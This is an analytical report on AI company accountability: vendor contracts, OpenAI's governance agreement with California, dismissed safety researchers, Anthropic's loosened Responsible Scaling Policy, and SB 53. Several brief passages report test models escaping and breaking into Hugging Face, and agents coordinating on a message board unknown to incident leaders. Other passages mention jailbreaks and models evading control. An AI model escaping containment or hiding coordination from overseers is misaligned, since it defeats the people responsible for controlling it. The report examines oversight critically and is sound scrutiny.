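A contract can turn some of a vendor's assurances into obligations. American regulators address contracts in separate guidance on outside suppliers. According to the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), that guidance covers planning, due diligence, negotiation, monitoring and termination. Negotiation is the bank's best chance to secure the right to pin a model version, receive notice of changes and conduct audits, because the vendor is still trying to win the sale.

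The contract also determines how much of the loss the vendor bears. It may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified claims against the customer. AI vendors have been most willing to offer one for copyright claims. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided they used the built-in filters. That indemnity would not help a bank whose assistant had given a customer ruinous advice.

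Software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's total liability, often at about a year's fees. If the invented bank pays $2 million a year and a bad update costs it $30 million in compensation, a cap of one year's fees would leave the bank with at least $28 million of the loss, however confidently the vendor had described the model as safe. A very large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard terms.

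Insurance may not cover the rest. An opinion article in American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025 while standard policies left significant gaps in coverage. Some insurers are also stating these gaps explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A bank should therefore check its policies against a specific failure, such as bad advice after an update, and ask the insurer in writing whether it would cover the resulting claims.

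The EU's AI Act deals with information rather than losses. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build those models into their own AI systems. A bank that builds its own assistant on a vendor's model would generally count as one. The documentation must explain what the model can and cannot do, and give the type and origin of the training data. The bank now has documentation for some of what it previously had to take on trust, although a general description of the data won't show whether the bank's test questions were included.

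Developers must keep the documentation up to date. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice have also agreed to answer downstream providers' requests for more information, normally within 14 days. The Act doesn't set a notice period for changes to a model. OpenAI released and withdrew its April 2025 update in less than a week, so a bank that asked about it on the first day might have received its answer after the withdrawal.

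## Who answers for a release: OpenAI's boards and its agreement with California

When OpenAI explained what went wrong with its GPT-4o update, it took the blame as a company and did not name the person who approved the release. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easier to believe if it has an accountable owner, meaning a named person or body with the authority to stop an activity and the duty to answer for it. Haddon-Cave proposed such owners, called duty holders, for British military flying.

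An accountable owner has to meet five conditions:

1. Outsiders can find out who makes the decision.
2. The owner can stop a release, even if the chief executive objects.
3. The owner learns the relevant facts before deciding.
4. The owner does not stand to gain from going ahead.
5. The owner loses something if the decision turns out to be careless or dishonest.

OpenAI is easier to check against these conditions than most AI companies because two state attorneys general have put many of its arrangements in writing.

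### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board later controlled a for-profit subsidiary. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats (Fortune, 2024).

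The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because most of the company's value lay in its staff, and many of them expected to sell shares at a high price. An owner's authority to stop something is therefore weaker if the people who would lose money can reverse the decision by threatening to leave.

The directors' complaint was partly about access to facts. Former directors criticized Altman's honesty again in May 2026, when they testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness on nonprofits said a board could not accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported. The lawyer had asked him to assume the claims were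 true, so his testimony is not evidence for them.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

After Altman's return, OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Instead, in October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The company's purpose is the foundation's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

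Both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. California's version is a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its main terms on safety are:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
| Priorities | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
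| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the foundation's board has an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| The committee's chair | The chair sits only on the foundation's board, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information on safety as its directors |
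| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one more person will sit only on the foundation's board |
| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission, and its leaders meet the attorney general's office regularly |

Delaware's terms are nearly the same. The lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, thought the result was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it a substantial improvement on the first plan.

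Two of the terms are weaker than they look. The foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The explicit power to halt applies to releases, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally. The committee's right of approval covers development as well as deployment, so it may extend to such tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right.

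### Who decides, and whether the committee has ever objected

OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone he designates, and lets the board reverse it. That meets the first condition on paper, but the GPT-4o update showed that OpenAI doesn't always name the person afterwards. Responsibility below the chief executive has recently shifted. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026, and OpenAI moved safety work into its research division, The Next Web reported. People who judge whether a model is safe now work in the same division as people who build it.

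The best public evidence that the committee uses its authority is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in Musk's lawsuit on May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had many other times caused a delay by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance and credits the company for it.

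Kolter's sworn testimony makes Weissman's criticism of the nonprofit look too strong. When the restructuring went through, Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter's testimony is still thin evidence about how a difficult case would go. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it can't judge how significant the delays were. Kolter also described requests that the company accepted, which doesn't show what would happen if it refused. There is no public case of the committee blocking a release outright.

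OpenAI could easily fix most of this by publishing a list of delays after it releases each model, with the reason for each delay and its length in days. It would need to redact some of the reasons but not the dates.

### What reaches the committee

The committee can act only on the information it receives. Before the Hugging Face break-in, even OpenAI's incident leaders had not heard about the agents' message board. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

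Two employees warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter from 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, which cites The New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar. If the account is right, the company had the information, but it went no further than executives who had a schedule to keep.

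The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff, though the foundation has hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Having no dedicated staff is not necessarily a breach of the memorandum, which requires the company to lend the foundation whatever staff it reasonably needs, but borrowed staff would be helping to supervise their own employer.

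Employees can also go to directors directly, but this may be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said human resources officially warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024). OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

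### Two directors out of eleven

For most of the first year, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. On September 9, 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021.

Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second non-overlapping director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts two such directors out of eleven and calls this the bare minimum, done at the last minute. The count is right, but the complaint about timing is a little unfair, since OpenAI still had about seven weeks before the deadline.

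Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the nine directors who also run the company to reach a majority of six on the foundation's board. They have a stronger position on the safety committee because the committee is smaller. It had four members after OpenAI reorganized it in September 2024, so if nobody else has joined or left, they are now two of its five members.

The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the attorneys general and called Christiano "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He will attend the company's board meetings without a vote. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

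In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) gave a much bleaker account himself, putting the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, mainly from people irreversibly losing control of AI. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behavior they can verify.

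A director who publishes that when he joins seems unlikely to approve everything he is shown. But when readers asked in the comments, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which barred former staff from disparaging the company, and that he had not addressed this in public before. He also said that he owns no OpenAI shares.

Other directors have more obvious conflicts. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras, and Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when Kolter joined it in 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement. The two directors who joined the board in July 2026 run companies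 that are OpenAI customers. In May the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating possible conflicts of interest.

Outsiders would find it nearly impossible to enforce the rule against considering shareholders' interests, because it governs directors' reasons. A director who votes for a release to protect an investment can say, sincerely or not, that the release serves humanity. Directors' investments are much easier to check, although owning shares in a supplier does not prove that a director would approve a dangerous model. The memorandum is weak on financial interests because it requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's own board decide who qualifies.

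### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement

The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California's attorney general relied on the truth of OpenAI's statements and kept all other legal rights, including the office's existing powers over charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Both officials can therefore act without owning shares or showing that anyone has lost money.

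Enforcing the terms requires knowing whether OpenAI has kept them. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them in September 2026. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because the relevant contracts, meetings and training sessions are private. It marked three as potentially broken: the terms on resources for the foundation, on the independence of the company's directors, and on considering only the mission.

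An attorney general can demand documents that campaigners cannot see, and California's attorney general has been investigating the Hugging Face incident. But an investigator needs some idea of what to ask for, and often gets it from an employee.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, whom it later named: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

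The three replied a week later in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling information and feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details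 from material before sharing it.

According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones during the investigation and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had worked on METR's investigation.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an investigation, or that it had invited METR in. The two sides disagree about whether confidential information reached anyone outside the company and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. By the end of October, OpenAI had not said publicly what the three had allegedly shared.

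OpenAI has good reason to keep some secrets, because details of an unrepaired security flaw could help an attacker. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy, though they would worry an honest investigator because they remove the record of what people sent. Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell whether a dismissal was justified or retaliatory.

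Most of OpenAI's employees presumably can't tell either. Even if the company was right, a cautious employee might now avoid talking to an outside investigator, and that affects how much anyone should infer from silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a company has broken a safety promise, and that staff would report a breach 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If nobody reports anything, the chance of a breach falls to:

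(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If fear cuts the reporting rate to 30%, the same silence leaves the chance at about 15%:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

Relying on employees to expose broken promises therefore works only as well as their confidence that they will keep their jobs.

### Which reports the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most capable models. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework violates the law.

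A protected employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This could help directors learn of concerns that managers would rather not pass on.

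METR and Redwood Research are not on the list of recipients, so SB 53 would not have protected the three researchers' disclosure even if they had given METR proof of a broken promise. California's general whistleblower law has a similar gap, since it mainly protects reports of suspected legal violations made to the government or inside the company. Whether breaking the memorandum would count as a legal violation is arguable, because the memorandum is a contract, but breaking it might also violate charity law.

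Employees anticipated part of this problem. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for stronger protection. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to promise not to retaliate, according to the text VentureBeat printed. Casar and the other House Democrats asked Altman for much the same promise in October 2026. Adding approved outside assessors to SB 53's list would give firmer protection than a promise, because the company could not later withdraw it.

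### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gives similar responsibilities to people outside the company. It is also a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trustees elect some of the directors through a special class of stock, and the number they elect is due to grow in stages to a majority of the board. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government.

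The trustees have fewer financial conflicts than most of OpenAI's directors, but their power is less direct. They can't halt a release themselves and would have to elect directors willing to halt it or to replace the chief executive. Those directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must set shareholders' interests aside on questions of safety.

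The trust appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic's management may well have welcomed both, so the appointments show little about whether the trustees would oppose management. Anthropic has not announced any case in which the trust removed a director or a director it appointed blocked a release.

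Under the terms announced in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Critics complained that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority. Its stock market listing in November 2026 should make such terms easier to check, because a listed company must file its charter with the Securities and Exchange Commission and generally report any change to it within four business days. The listing also gave employees protection under federal law if they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Such fraud could include a false statement to investors about safety.

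The listing also makes the trust's power harder to use. If directors chosen by the trustees held back a major model, the share price could fall the same day, and employees who own shares would see how much money the decision had cost them. OpenAI's board faced an employee revolt in 2023, even though the employees' shares were not publicly traded.

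## Promises a company can rewrite: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's board must also consult the company's trustees before changing its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but doesn't need their consent. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which AI risks a company will assess and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

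In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and nine months later it announced that it had delayed training its next model anyway.

### The promise of 2023

The first version of the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. But Anthropic itself chose and ran the tests that would show when a model had reached a level, and it could rewrite the policy.

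A year later, Anthropic checked its own compliance and admitted several lapses, listed in its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic thought all of this posed minimal risk, which is easy to accept for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that underestimates a model's ability can keep a company from noticing that the model now requires the safeguards it promised. An outsider would have struggled to find any of these lapses, so Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting them.

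### Five changes that loosened the policy

Anthropic usually explains its revisions, and some added requirements. In October 2024, for example, it added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. Five other changes made the policy easier to satisfy. "Level 3" in the table refers to the stricter safeguards that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4, on May 22, 2025.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Timing |
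|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months between full rounds of testing instead of three | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them | Just after the late round |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk at that level | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
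| February 2026 | No more promise to pause whatever competitors do | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Two weeks after Anthropic said one threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| July 2026 | A narrower threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | The threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement | One week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed it |

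The May 2025 change was small and the argument for it was reasonable. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters on almost any request, than through a stolen copy. Ryan Greenblatt objected publicly that Anthropic had weakened its requirement just before it had to meet it. Both points can be true, but because of the timing, an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind about insiders or had found that it couldn't stop them.

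### What Anthropic removed, kept and added in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic ended that commitment in Version 3.0, and now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

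Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal the model or get around its filters. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

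Anthropic kept those existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out the policy, and a process for staff to report violations. It added risk reports every three to six months, outside review of some of them, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of dated goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic set these goals itself and, by its own judgment, has met at least one early. That goal was to build an automated system that attacks the company's filters and finds weaknesses at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people who report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had built the system by October 6, 2026, almost three months ahead of its target date.

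It also made two conditional promises to delay development and deployment, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures and delay until it does.

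Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

### The argument about pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

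How much a lone pause helps depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose four companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with their own models. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If one company stops and the others don't change, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%, which is about a quarter less. But if the danger is that terrorists will use whichever model is least protected, a pause by a careful company removes almost none of it. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for accidents with its own systems. The argument could still hold for accidents if pausing made its competitors less careful.

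A more basic objection is that the old promise was most valuable when Anthropic had close competitors, which is the case it removed. Pausing is easy for a company without close competitors, so a promise to pause in that case reveals little. Every developer can also use the same argument, and if each waits for the others to pause, none will. The conditional promises partly address this, since a group of companies could all make them. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to know.

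Critics have also faulted the risk reports, which now provide much of the assurance that the promise once did. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In August, Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in the next report Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

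### How close the old promise came to binding

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under the current policy, Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is progressing twice as fast as it otherwise would, plausibly because of automated research.

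In July Anthropic narrowed the second case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual speed. AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the trend shows no sign of runaway acceleration. That is a defensible reading of a threshold that Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

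Anthropic's August report, which covered its models as of July 15, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

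In a November 10 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

The 2025 versions of the policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, but they defined it differently, so nobody can be sure that Anthropic would have met the old threshold too. If it had, it would have needed the matching safeguards before it could train or deploy such a model. Version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to stop, but it does require a program of work that includes ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and public reports on the results. Anthropic dropped the old promise less than nine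 months before it might have had to stop training or deployment to keep it.

### Why a promise that can be amended is weak evidence

A company facing a costly promise can keep it, break it openly, or amend it first. Call the costs of these K, B and A. If the company cares only about cost, it will keep the promise when

K < min(A, B)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a delay would cost a company $400 million and an open breach would cost it $1 billion in lost customers, staff and trust. The company would accept the delay. But if it could publish a well-argued revision and lose only $150 million in goodwill, it would revise. A high penalty for breaking a promise therefore provides little assurance if the company can amend the promise cheaply. A company with real scruples might delay anyway, but outsiders would then be relying on those scruples and would need evidence of them.

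Making the promise permanent would cause other problems. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that this ability didn't require stronger safeguards at the levels it had first considered. If Anthropic couldn't have changed the 2023 text, it would have had to spend effort on a danger it no longer believed in, and to keep testing every three months when its staff thought less frequent but better tests would reveal more. It also couldn't have added its threshold for AI research, which turned out to matter most. A sensible compromise is to let a company tighten its policy easily but make the policy hard to loosen.

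Requiring advance notice is one way to make the policy harder to loosen. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If it had to give 90 days' notice, the May 2025 change would have taken effect on August 12, and Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay its release. A notice period would also delay the correction of rules that are stricter than they need to be, but a company can usually tolerate 90 days of unnecessary caution.

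Anthropic does well at giving reasons for its changes, but reasons are the easiest part to supply, since a capable company can find a respectable argument for almost any change. An argument is more convincing if the company made it before the change became convenient, or has followed it when doing so hurt its interests.

Requiring outside approval would do the most to make the policy harder to amend. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to order an outside review of a risk report, though Mowshowitz noted that they had not done so for the August report. They still can't veto changes to the policy. Letting them veto any change that weakens a safeguard would be a modest step, because they already elect some of the directors.

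Timing is the most revealing of these signs, and it counts against Anthropic. All five changes in the table came around the time the old wording was about to matter or was becoming hard to satisfy. That could be innocent, because people examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it. The dates don't establish which explanation is right, but they are a good reason to want notice of changes and a veto over them.

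### The delay of November 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had acted on this. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it then had, and had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

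None of Anthropic's remaining promises seems to have required this. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Under the policy, the company would only "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic therefore voluntarily did something close to what it had stopped promising to do, at real expense.

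That is better evidence of Anthropic's character than any version of the policy, but it is only one case. By the method used earlier for clean test runs, one success in one trial shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%. Anthropic also chose when to delay and for how long. A promise is most useful when keeping it would mean a year's delay while a competitor is about to take the lead. A six-week delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in that situation.

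Outsiders can easily check the pause in general releases, because they can see whether a new model goes on sale. The training delay is harder to check, because only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have started. Anthropic's stock market listing makes its claim of a delay more believable, since misleading shareholders about a major product could lead to lawsuits.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. A small effect would be expected if competitors keep training and Anthropic continues its own research during the delay, and it supports Anthropic's argument that a company can't slow the field much alone. But the estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gave up by delaying, which is what matters in judging its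 willingness to make sacrifices for safety, or how much safer the next model will be if the company spends the six weeks securing it.

Anthropic has not yet turned any of this into a rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes the company's actions as "steps which we hope to formalize over time" (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* reports that Amodei also warned in that essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026).

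### Promises by other companies

Anthropic is not unusual in loosening its commitments. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Anthropic has also strengthened some commitments, sometimes in the same revision that loosened others, so a fair tally would count both kinds of change across companies.

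The same week, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released an index in which seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the index found companies had reversed bans on military use and gone back on their red lines. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, less than five months after dropping its promise to pause. Such a ranking compares companies with one another, so a company can stay at the top while lowering its own standards.

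The White House commitments of 2023 are a better test of whether companies keep their word, because all the signatories made similar promises and no company could rewrite them alone. Seven companies signed in July 2023 and nine more signed later, agreeing among other things to test their models before release and protect the models' weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, because the scores counted only public evidence and companies have some reason to keep security measures private. But two years after the first companies signed, the public still couldn't tell whether most of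 the signatories had kept their promise to protect weights.

A vague promise can stop constraining a company without anyone amending it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on aligning superintelligent AI. In May 2024 both leaders of the team responsible for this research left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

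The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, though many people remember it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. If, for illustration, OpenAI's total had tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 0.25% after four. It was also unclear whether the team would get the full amount every year or a quarter of it. OpenAI could have made both points clear by pledging a fixed number of processor-hours per year and publishing how many the team had used.

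## Promises with legal force: OpenAI's risk tiers and California's SB 53

No law governed OpenAI's computing pledge, so the company could leave it vague and let it lapse. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some safety promises legal force by requiring the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing three models without the risk ratings described in its framework.

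### What SB 53 requires

The framework rules apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text of the law, lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the company's internal use of its own models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

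SB 53 leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company, but once the company has chosen them it has several duties:

- It must comply with its framework.
- By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results. It can do this in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.
- It must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These stay confidential.
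- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier version, described by the California State Assembly, would have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

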